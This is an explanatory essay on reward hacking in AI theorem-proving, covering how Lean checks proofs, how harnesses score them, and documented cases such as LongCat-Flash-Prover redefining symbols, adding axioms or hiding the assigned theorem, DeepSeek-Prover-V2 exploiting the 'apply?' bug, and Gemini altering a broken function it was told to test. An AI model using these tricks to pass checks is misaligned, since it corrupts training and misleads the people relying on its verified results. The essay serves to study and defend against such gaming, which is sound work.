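# Whether machine-checked proof removes reward hacking or moves it to statements and trusted software

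## How a proof checker turns a model's output into a reward

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that lets people write theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks the proofs mechanically. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual, and people now use it to check mathematics and to prove that software behaves as intended. In the last few years, AI developers have also used proof assistants to train language models. They ask a model for a proof, run the proof assistant on it, and train the model on whether the proof passes.

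Models under training often find ways to score well without doing the work. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a logic, so it looks impossible to cheat. It is less clear whether the checker removes the problem or moves it to the statement of the theorem and the software around the checker. The answer depends on what happens to a proof between the model's output and the score.

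### A statement and its proof

A theorem in Lean has two parts, and a very small one shows both. It is a variant of an example in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026):

```
theorem swap_sides (m n : Nat) (h : m = n) : n = m := by
  exact h.symm
```

Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement that, for any natural numbers m and n, if m equals n (an assumption named h), then n equals m. The proof comes after the `:=`. The word `by` introduces tactics, which are commands Lean follows to build a proof, and the single tactic here reverses the equation in h.

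In training, the model usually supplies only the proof, while the statement comes from a researcher, a benchmark or a translation program. Lean can check the proof because the rules of the logic determine whether it is correct, but it can't check whether the statement expresses what someone intended. If the person who wrote `swap_sides` wanted a theorem about real numbers but typed `Nat` by mistake, Lean would still accept the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means.

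### From text to a checked proof

Suppose a model receives the statement above and returns the line `exact h.symm`. Lean receives this line as a string of characters, which passes through the stages described in the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*.

The parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree, checking only that the text is grammatical. A Lean file can change the grammar at any point by defining new notation, which the next command can use. A person who reads `n = m` as equality is therefore trusting that nothing earlier in the file, or in the libraries it imports, has given the symbol another meaning.

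The elaborator, a large part of Lean, then translates what the user wrote into a much simpler core language. In this example it works out that `=` compares two natural numbers and that `h.symm` is shorthand for a library lemma, `Eq.symm`, applied to `h`. It runs the tactic and assembles a proof term, here roughly "the function that takes `m`, `n` and `h` and returns `Eq.symm h`". Most failed attempts end at this stage. If the model had written `exact h`, the elaborator would have reported a mismatch, because `h` establishes `m = n` and the goal is `n = m`.

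During elaboration, Lean also runs tactics and other extensions. These are programs, and the Lean developers warn that they can perform arbitrary actions on the machine. The machine may therefore execute code that the model wrote before anyone has a verdict on its submission.

The last stage is the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a finished proof follows the rules. In Lean, a proposition is a type, meaning a kind of value, as in programming. A proof is a value of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking its type. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, describes the steps. The kernel checks that the name is not already in use and that the statement is well formed. It then infers the proof term's type and compares it with the statement. For `swap_sides`, the inferred type is "for all m and n, if m = n then n = m", which matches the statement,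 so the kernel accepts the proof.

The kernel does not receive the original text. It takes as given the core-language statement and any axioms (statements that a proof may use without proving them) that the file introduces, and it relies on the logic being consistent.

### Why the kernel is small

Lean's elaborator, tactics and libraries are too large for anyone to vouch for line by line, and users extend them all the time. The designers therefore gave none of this code responsibility for correctness. A tactic may search for a proof by any method, but it has to produce a proof term, which the kernel checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes Adam Chlipala's textbook account of this idea, known as the de Bruijn criterion: to believe a proof, "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search" and rely on a small checker that examines the result.

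If the proof checker works, it doesn't matter where a proof came from. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives the example of aesop, a library that finds proofs automatically. Its developers built part of it on a definition that Lean's logic forbids. They marked the definition as unsafe, which keeps it out of proofs but still lets aesop use it to search for them. Nobody has to trust aesop, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs it produces. A language model can supply candidate proofs in the same way, and its inner workings don't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof.

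The length of a proof should stop mattering too. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Since outsiders cannot have followed the argument, any confidence they have in the result rests on the kernel and the statement.

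Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, is small enough for other people to write their own version from scratch. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes this as more than an afternoon's work but well within the reach of amateurs. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for proof checkers, listed about three dozen of them, written in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Lean's official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, and the fastest alternative took about one minute. A second kernel by a different author is useful because the two are unlikely to share the same bug.

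The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware whose failure could let a false claim pass as proved. Lean's small kernel is meant to shrink it, but how far it shrinks depends on how people use Lean. If they export a proof to a separate file and run an independent checker on it, they trust Lean's logic, that checker, the compiler for the language it is written in, the operating system and the hardware. If they keep the proof inside Lean, as they usually do, they also trust the parser and the elaborator. So the claim that only the kernel needs to be trusted holds for exported proofs, but it does not automatically hold for a reward that comes from an ordinary run of Lean.

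### The harness

Training needs a number, so code called the harness runs the proof assistant on a model's output and turns the kernel's verdict on the term into a reward or score. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives the simplest design as a function g, where g(Y) = 1 if the proof Y passes Lean and g(Y) = 0 if it does not. Under this function, the answer `exact h.symm` earns 1 and `exact h` earns 0.

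Some designs also reward partial progress. Kim and Yun's method gives a failed proof different credit for the tactics before its first error than for those after it. This provides a richer signal, but the partial credit comes from the elaborator's error log because there is no complete proof for the kernel to check.

Even a reward of just 1 or 0 can be wrong. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unfinished proofs. A file containing it still compiles, with only a warning, so a harness has to check for it. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) guided a proof search with Kimina Lean Server, a harness that compiles each proof and scans it for `sorry`. They then listed the axioms that each compiled proof depended on. Some proofs by one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had passed both checks but still depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the placeholder, which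 can be used to "prove" any statement. On PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, they rejected 4 proofs from ordinary sampling and 11 from the search when the model had 32 attempts per problem, and 8 and 19 respectively when it had 128. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to the search procedure.

These numbers are small, but the kind of failure is instructive. The kernel correctly verified that each proof followed from the axioms in use, one of which was worthless. The harness then reported success without noting that the result depended on those axioms.

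Lean's developers built *Comparator*, a more careful harness, for a series of competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. The organiser writes the statement in one file, the contestant's proof goes in another, and a third lists the axioms the proof may use. Comparator builds the proof inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop the submitted code from touching anything outside it. It exports the result and compares the theorem and every definition used in its statement with the organiser's version. Then it checks the axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again, and through a second, independent kernel if the organiser asks for one. A pass means that the contestant proved the organiser's statement, used only permitted axioms and satisfied the kernel.

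Lean's developers consider this much machinery unnecessary for everyday mathematics. They recommend it for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", and they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. This classification is reasonable even when there is no malicious intent, because training favours any text that the harness accepts. Comparator also has a trusted computing base. Its guarantees assume a secure sandbox, correct code in the tool, no bug shared by all the kernels in use, and an organiser who wrote down the right theorem.

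### Training on the reward, and hacking it

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, each attempt gets a reward, and the training algorithm makes the higher-rewarded attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. The older alternative is a second model trained to imitate human judgements. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in checking programs, describes the usual method. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the checker gives each a 0 or a 1. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

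Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts two. If an accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof gets a training weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. The weights depend only on whether Lean accepts each proof, so a worthless proof that is accepted gets the same +1.7 as a good one. As Gupta and Joshi note, the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

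This allows reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a developer might check a sorting function with three unit tests, each pairing a list with its sorted version. A program that recognises those three lists and returns the stored answers passes every test without sorting anything. Weak tests are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker, allowed repeated tries, got a repair known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems.

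How often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Egashira and colleagues added a single exploitable flaw, a false reward for answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on their arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. Both groups introduced the errors on purpose, and neither used a proof checker. The lesson still applies to proof checking, because a flaw in a proof-checking pipeline is likely to be like the second kind, rarely triggered at first but perfectly repeatable once a model has found it.

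*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as free of reward hacking in the older sense, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. It recognizes one remaining failure, in which incorrect answers pass the check. With a proof checker, these false acceptances can arise in five places.

- The harness may score a different theorem from the one assigned, or an unfinished proof, or a result that the submitted code has tampered with.
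- The proof may depend on an axiom that nobody meant to allow.
- The kernel may contain a bug and accept an invalid derivation.
- The formal statement may say something other than what its author intended.
- Where the theorem concerns a program or a machine, the mathematical model of that system may differ from the real one.

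## The claim that proof checking gives a reward that cannot be gamed

AI developers took up formal mathematics partly because a program can check the results. An early OpenAI post compares proving theorems to playing games, where AI had already done very well, because in both cases a machine can decide whether an attempt succeeded. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes Lean as an environment that grounds a model's reasoning and lets it learn. Kim and Yun call Lean a "symbolic process oracle". These descriptions don't rule out cheating, but it is easy to assume that an automatic verdict can't be gamed.

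The weak form of the claim is that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests or a model that judges answers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* takes roughly this view, stating that formal verification supplies "unusually clean correctness signals" if the harness exposes them in enough detail. The strong form is that a model can earn the reward only by proving what the developer wanted proved.

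Few people explicitly state the strong form as a claim about training. It appears more often as a claim that finished results can be trusted. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes a system in which Lean's kernel is supposed to catch every error in proof generation, "whether accidental or deliberate". Harmonic, which makes the prover Aristotle, advertises a "machine-checkable guarantee of correctness" that removes the need for human review, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*. Introducing Harmonic's founders in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz suggested that verifiable outputs could give people a superintelligence they can trust without understanding how it works. He also said that, in principle, only the computing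 power for reinforcement learning limits Aristotle's performance. That claim depends on the strong form, because extra training against a flawed reward can make a model better at exploiting the flaw.

More careful versions of the claim state conditions. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which uses untrusted search programs to settle questions in algebra, says those programs cannot get a false theorem past the kernel "relative to the official encoding and permitted axioms". *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviews any proof. People instead ask whether the proof checked and whether the statement is the intended one. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes the same distinction and adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

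### What proof removes

The weak form of this claim has good support. A learned judge can reward an argument for looking right, and a model trained against that judge can learn to write arguments that look right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several verifiers as the source of reward for a model trained on mathematics problems. At each checkpoint, it sampled 1,000 training questions and compared the rewards with the verdicts of another model, GPT-4o. One verifier was a small language model that had done well on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose well above GPT-4o's, and the training later collapsed. The other verifiers stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but they would not easily explain why only one verifier drifted away from it.

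Unlike graders that can reward plausible prose, a proof checker's kernel rejects an argument with even one missing step, however confident the explanation or familiar the outline.

Proof also closes the gap between the inputs a developer tested and all the others. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a function called `Find`, which looks for a value x in a list and returns a position i. Its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do, has three clauses:

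- The position i lies between 0 and the length of the list.
- If i is less than the length, the item at i is x.
- No item before i is x.

A result equal to the length therefore means that x isn't in the list. A program verifier accepts `Find` only if it can prove all three clauses for every list and every x, so storing the answers to a few tests no longer works.

These gains are large enough to justify preferring a proof checker wherever a task can be stated formally. The stronger claim, that the reward cannot be gamed, needs more support, starting with a definition of gaming.

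### What "cannot be gamed" would mean

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, provided the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which measures what the developer wants, with a proxy reward, which the training uses. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action, or for a language model, of each output. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Formally, two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

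J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected values of the two rewards.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. So a proxy can leave things out and still be safe, but it is hard to tell in advance which omissions are harmless.

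Skalse and colleagues then prove that unhackability is a very strong condition. If the available policies include a region in which action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. When two linear functions increase fastest in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Other unhackable pairs always exist for a finite list of policies, but training adjusts a language model's probabilities in very small steps.

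A binary proof reward is hackable if even one text passes the check without proving the intended claim. Let g be the harness's reward of 1 or 0, and let R be 1 if the output proves what the developer had in mind and 0 otherwise. The expected value of g is the share of attempts accepted, and the expected value of R is the share that succeed. A policy that proves the intended claim 30% of the time, and otherwise fails the check, scores 0.3 on both. A policy that always writes the flawed text scores 1 on g and 0 on R.

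The definition also counts harmless cases. If Lean times out on some valid proofs, a model could raise its reward while lowering its true success rate by replacing those proofs with a smaller number of faster ones that pass. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, and they are generally less worried by behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward than by the reverse.

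A sensible version of the strong form therefore requires only that there be no false acceptances, meaning that g is never 1 when R is 0. The share of attempts that truly succeed is then at least the share that earn the reward. If training raises the acceptance rate to 90%, the real success rate must be at least 90%, which an ordinary test suite can't guarantee.

But the guarantee covers only what R measures. A developer may also want the model to write readable proofs or to avoid interfering with the machine it runs on. Even a perfect proof checker is a hackable proxy for those wider wishes. Skalse and colleagues conclude the same about rewards for narrow tasks in general when the true reward is broad human values.

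### The premises the strong form needs

Five things must be true for the harness's acceptance to show that the model did what the developer wanted. Each corresponds to a different place where a false acceptance can arise.

1. The theorem that the checker verified is the theorem that the developer assigned.
2. The proof uses only permitted axioms, and those axioms are consistent.
3. The checker is sound, so it accepts only valid derivations.
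4. The formal statement says what the developer meant.
5. If the theorem concerns a deployed system, the mathematics describes that system.

The first three premises together establish that the assigned statement follows from acceptable axioms. Without the first, the model may have proved something easier. Ma and colleagues note that a model can raise its reward by changing the question, for example by weakening what a program must guarantee or by ruling out difficult inputs. The second matters because every statement follows from a contradiction. Vamshi and Yang rejected proofs for depending on `sorryAx`, which violates this premise.

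Comparator enforces much of this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to settle mathematical conjectures, accepts a proof only if it passes Comparator. The model works in one container, an isolated software environment, where it has full control of the command line. Comparator runs in another with a clean copy of Lean, and only the text of the proof crosses between them, so nothing the model does to its own copy of Lean affects the check.

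Running a kernel cannot confirm that it is sound, however many proofs it handles correctly. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) classifies soundness as a statement about infinitely many cases, which the kernel would refute by accepting a single bad proof, and notes that Lean's current kernel has no certificate of soundness.

The fourth premise lies outside the checker. If someone forgot the third clause of `Find`, a program that always returned the length of the list would satisfy the other two without looking at any items, and the verifier would be right to accept it. In *Re:Form* (2025), researchers trained a model to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They rewarded specifications that the verifier found consistent with the code, and the model learned to write weak ones that passed trivially. This was reward hacking that involved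 no bug in the verifier. In response, the researchers added another reward that compared the logical strength of specifications.

A reward for proofs about software or machines needs the fifth premise, but a reward for pure mathematics doesn't. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* explains why mathematics alone can't establish this premise. A proof about a model of a system applies to the real system only if the model includes everything the real system can do, which is an empirical claim.

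Some people who build these rewards already plan for models gaming the verifier. Ma and colleagues train models to write verified programs, and their harness runs an audit that overrides the verifier. The audit compares the returned specification with the original and looks for commands that assume what the model was meant to prove. A complete, honest proof scores between 2 and 3 points, and an honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes the verifier with an altered specification scores between −1 and 0. One that assumes its conclusion scores −2 or less, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. These penalties would be unnecessary if the strong form of the claim held for the verifier alone.

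### The argument that theorem provers are not adversarially robust

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, disputes the strong form of this claim. It was written by people who write formal proofs themselves, for anyone who hopes to build a superintelligence by using formal proof to reinforce good reasoning. A system is adversarially robust if it holds up against someone who is trying to break it, as opposed to someone who makes honest mistakes.

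Several of their examples concern proofs that establish the wrong thing. A person might prove that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's behaviour, but only by assuming that the program always finishes, which can make the result nearly worthless. They also asked an early version of Google's model Gemini to write tests for a sorting function they had deliberately broken. Gemini corrected the function, tested its own version and reported that it passed.

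Other examples concern the proof assistants themselves. ACL2, an older one, lets users open a section of code that the system trusts without checking, and the post uses this feature to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. One could object that a careful reader would notice the trust marker, but the writers say they assume their coworkers are AIs with a tendency to reward hack. For Agda, another proof assistant, they counted 9 open and 74 closed reports under the label for proofs of False, a statement that is never true and implies every other statement.

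The examples vary in strength. The writers complain that a model might use the axiom of choice, which can make a proof useless for computing an answer. But the axiom is standard in Lean, and a harness can forbid it where that matters. They also admit that they couldn't yet name a case in which an obscure proof of False had encouraged false confidence in anyone. Still, their examples show that "Lean accepted it" is too vague to be a guarantee.

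The first comment agrees with the title but disputes the pessimism. Its writer says that theorem provers are "much closer than other systems" to being robust, and that repairing them would be a promising route for anyone who needs a robust system to train against. The commenter blames a lack of effort and says the main problem is that Lean runs arbitrary code while it compiles a file, whereas the kernel has no known holes. The commenter also writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them are random rather than adversarial. A later copy of the thread has a comment pointing to Comparator, which addresses much of the complaint about code running during compilation.

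The remark about the kernel now looks weaker. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* reports that Lean's developers have since fixed a soundness bug in the kernel that someone found with an OpenAI model's help, and then three more soundness problems that OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing by AI. The commenter's comparison still holds, because developers can find and repair a specific bug in a small checker, whereas nobody knows how to list the weaknesses of a learned judge.

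A follow-up post, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, describes a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, who wrote it, on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max bets that one will, because reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and he sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. Thomas, who writes and reviews extensions to Lean, also expects cheating and more soundness bugs, but he bets against because he thinks exploits are brittle. For example, one recent bug allowed a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, using a malformed definition. When someone writes that definition as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

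Neither side of this bet argues that the reward cannot be gamed. Thomas argues that experts would catch a bad proof, and he may well be right about a famous conjecture. But a training run rewards thousands of obscure proofs, most of which no expert reads. Developers could automate some of his checks and add them to the harness, which would make cheating harder but also add more software that has to be correct.

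### Why a rare flaw matters

GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, argued that an exploit should not be dismissed as noise even if it turns up in only one attempt in a thousand, because a model that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker, and training will then reinforce the exploit.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast an exploit can spread during training. Suppose an honest attempt at a theorem succeeds 30% of the time and an exploit passes 98% of the time, so the exploit's average advantage is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. Suppose also that the exploit appears in 0.1% of attempts at the start, or odds of 1 to 999. In a simple model of training with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies those odds by e^(0.1 × 0.68), or about 1.07. The exploit reaches half of all attempts when the odds have grown 999-fold,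 which takes ln(999) / 0.068, or about 102 updates.

| Updates | Attempts using the exploit | Attempts rewarded | Attempts that prove the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| 34 | 1.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| 68 | 9.3% | 36.3% | 27.2% |
| 102 | 50.7% | 64.5% | 14.8% |
| 136 | 91.2% | 92.0% | 2.6% |

The reward barely changes for the first 34 updates, then climbs steeply. Someone who watched only the reward would think the model was learning to prove theorems.

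Making the exploit rarer does little to slow its spread in this model. If it started in one attempt in a million, it would reach half of attempts after about 204 updates, so a thousandfold reduction only doubles the time. The exploit would need about 864 updates if honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, and about 71 if they always failed. Exploits therefore spread fastest on the theorems a model can't prove, which are often the ones a developer most wants to see proved. The calculation assumes that honest proving never improves, and it leaves out the rescaling of rewards within each group of attempts, which can favour the exploit further. For example, if seven honest attempts fail and one exploit passes, the exploit gets a training weight of about +2.6.

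GasStationManager worried that the usual set-up rewards a model for breaking the checker and alerts nobody when this happens. One remedy in the thread is to plant canaries, theorems known to be false, among the training problems, because any accepted proof of one would expose a flaw. But developers who discard every model caught this way may end up selecting models that avoid the canaries. Jason Rute, replying in the thread, doubted that a language model would try to prove something blatantly false. He also questioned the premise of an endless arms race, since developers could reduce the code they have to trust to a small, heavily inspected core. That December, though, Rute (2025) wrote that Lean still had no clear notion of "correctness" for adversarial situations.

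The calculation is limited because training can't reinforce an exploit the model never tries. Suppose each update uses 8,000 attempts. An exploit with a probability of one in a thousand appears about eight times per update. At one in a million, it appears about once in 125 updates, and at one in a trillion, it would almost certainly never appear in a run of 1,000 updates. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) gives the example of a program learning to win at Go, which could in theory win by hacking the computer that runs the game. But that strategy can be very far from anything an ordinary Go player does.

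A developer can't determine such a probability from the checker alone, because it also depends on the model. A small prover that has only written tactics may be unable to find an exploit that requires a deep understanding of Lean's kernel. A model that can read the kernel's source code is much more likely to find one, and AI systems have already found soundness bugs in Lean when people asked them to look.

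## Whether the assigned theorem was the one checked

The kernel checks the core-language term that the elaborator produces, and it has no record of the theorem the developer assigned. A harness can therefore report a false success even though the kernel made no mistake. Sometimes the theorem never reaches the kernel, and Lean finishes without an error because it had nothing to check. In other cases, the model leaves the theorem's text unchanged but edits what surrounds it, so that the same symbols translate into an easier statement.

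Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example of how a file can change what a statement means. The plus sign has no fixed meaning in Lean. To interpret `1 + 0`, the elaborator looks up an instance, which is a registered definition of how to add values of a given type, and any file can register a new one. Rute's first line registers multiplication as the way to add natural numbers. His second line states that 1 + 0 = 0, and Lean accepts a one-word proof because the statement now means 1 × 0 = 0.

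This theorem passes all the ordinary checks, but none of them compares it with the theorem that was assigned. The file compiles, and lean4checker, which runs compiled declarations through the kernel again, reports no errors. The command that lists a theorem's axioms gives no warning. Even a user who asks Lean to display the theorem sees "1 + 0 = 0", because Lean turns the term back into ordinary notation before printing it.

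A changed symbol is much harder to notice in a competition problem than in an obviously false statement like 1 + 0 = 0, because the assigned theorem is usually true and a reported proof of it is unsurprising.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model learned such tricks during training at Meituan, a Chinese technology company. The 560-billion-parameter model could compile its attempts in Lean and revise them. The harness checked that each submission compiled and that its target theorem matched the assigned one, but the model could edit everything else in the file. This freedom has a legitimate use, because long proofs often need helper lemmas, which must come before the theorem.

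Around the 80th training step, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply. The team investigated the jump and found that the model was cheating. They wrote a small parser that turns each Lean file into a syntax tree, and compared that tree with the original problem to find forbidden changes. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80.

To measure the difference, the team had one version of the model from each run write proofs for 1,024 training problems. The table shows how many proofs remained after each check.

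| Check | Hacking model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax tree passes inspection | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The original harness would have accepted 999 proofs from the hacking model, but 713 of them (71%) failed the inspection. It would also have wrongly scored the hacking model 29 percentage points above the repaired model, which wrote 74% more proofs that passed all the checks. Wang and colleagues don't report these figures for step 80, so it is unclear whether cheating made the hacking model worse at honest proofs or only stopped it from improving.

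The repair was incomplete. Of the 702 proofs that the old harness would have accepted from the repaired model, 203 still failed the inspection. The model may have kept some of its earlier behavior because training resumed at step 80, after the surge had begun. The inspection may also reject some legitimate proofs. Wang and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations, and they do not report checking the other 499 proofs with an independent tool.

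### How the model changed the problem

Wang and colleagues compared the cheating proofs with the original problems and identified nine patterns. They illustrate the patterns with a 2025 Putnam competition problem about a non-empty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is also in S, and the task is to show that S contains every positive integer.

Four of the patterns change what the statement means. The model can introduce new notation or macros, replace a function such as exponentiation with one that always returns 0, register an instance under which every number divides every other, or alter a definition that the problem relies on. If the problem had defined 2025 as a named constant, for example, a model could reset the constant to 15. The difference 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ would then become 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ, which is 0. Every positive integer divides 0, so if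 S contained one positive integer it would contain them all, and the proof would take a few lines.

Two patterns add an assumption, either as an axiom or as a variable that Lean attaches to later theorems. Any statement follows from a contradictory assumption. Another pattern uses Lean's marker for unsafe definitions so that a proof can cite the theorem it is supposed to prove. In the last two, the assigned theorem never reaches the kernel, because the model either substitutes a trivial theorem with the same name or inserts a command that stops Lean from reading the rest of the file. With that command in place, Lean reports no errors, and a harness that searches the text still finds the assigned theorem below it.

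Wang and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred. But the comparison of target theorems rejected only 4 of the hacking model's 1,003 compiled proofs, so crude substitution explains very little of the surge.

Inspecting syntax has its own weaknesses. A syntax tree describes the text before elaboration, and identical text can produce different terms. A Lean file can also change Lean's grammar, so a separate parser has to forbid such changes or it may read the file differently from Lean. Forbidding them rejects some legitimate proofs, since people have good reasons to define notation and local instances. The nine patterns also come from one model's behaviour, and further training would reward any trick the inspection didn't cover.

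### The "apply?" bug

Some false proofs contain nothing that this kind of inspection would normally forbid. The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in April 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the small model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had not, raising the total from 49 to 62 of 658. They called this finding unexpected and described it as "skill discovery" by reinforcement learning.

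At least some of that skill came from a bug in Lean. While writing a proof, people use the tactic `apply?` to search the library for a lemma that would help with the current step, then replace the tactic once they have a suitable one. When `apply?` can't finish the step, Lean fills the gap with the `sorry` placeholder and normally warns that the theorem depends on it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that in versions of Lean before 4.20.0, this warning could disappear when the placeholder interacted with a mismatch between universe levels, the ranks into which Lean sorts types to avoid paradoxes. Lean then reported success without producing a theorem that had passed the usual kernel check.

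One of the affected proofs was for a problem in miniF2F, another set of competition problems. The theorem states that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. This is true and follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The model stated a version of that inequality, put `apply?` in place of part of the inequality's proof, and continued to the conclusion.

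DeepSeek had published its proofs, and by early May 2025 Lean users were discussing the fault on the community's chat server. Some argued that DeepSeek should have run lean4checker. Rute replied that this would not have been enough, because lean4checker rechecks whatever a compiled file contains but doesn't verify that a particular theorem is there, so even an empty file would pass. He added that people had expected a theorem to go unchecked by the kernel only if someone put special code before it, whereas DeepSeek's model had used ordinary tactics inside the proof.

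The confirmed effect on the scores was small. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three false proofs, one in miniF2F and two by the 7-billion-parameter model in PutnamBench. This count doesn't establish how many of the 13 extra problems had false proofs. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

It is also unclear how much the bug distorted the training. Chris Bailey, a participant in the discussion, found it interesting that the model had apparently not learned to use the bug everywhere, even though doing so would always have worked. Rute thought the bug had probably affected both the training and the reported results, but could have been much worse. Lean has a debugging option that skips the kernel, and a model that discovered it would soon stop learning to prove anything. Developers would notice that collapse and never release the model, but they can miss a subtler flaw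 before release.

### Auditing every proof

The problem continued after the fix because researchers often stay on an old version of Lean to keep their results comparable. Vamshi and Yang ran their proof search, which appeared in August 2026, on Lean 4.15.0. That version still had the fault, and DeepSeek's small model got false proofs past their harness.

Vamshi and Yang began their audit with the signs that DeepSeek's own report had described, the `apply?` tactic and certain lemmas about cardinal numbers. They treated these signs only as grounds for suspicion. They listed the axioms of every proof that compiled, suspicious or not, and rejected only those that depended on `sorryAx`. When a rejected proof contained a suspicious construction, they removed the construction and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

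The audit reduced the search's apparent advantage over ordinary sampling. With 128 attempts per problem, the search had seemed to solve 44 PutnamBench problems and ordinary sampling 18. After the audit, the counts were 25 and 10, so the gap fell from 26 problems to 15. Part of the original gap came from the search finding more instances of a bug.

Surprisingly, when Vamshi and Yang audited three models on four benchmarks, they found false proofs only from DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench. On one set of 200 physics problems, the suspicious pattern appeared in attempts at only one problem, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model didn't know the physics material well enough to write the surrounding code that the exploit needed. This may also explain why the model hadn't used the exploit everywhere, which had puzzled Bailey.

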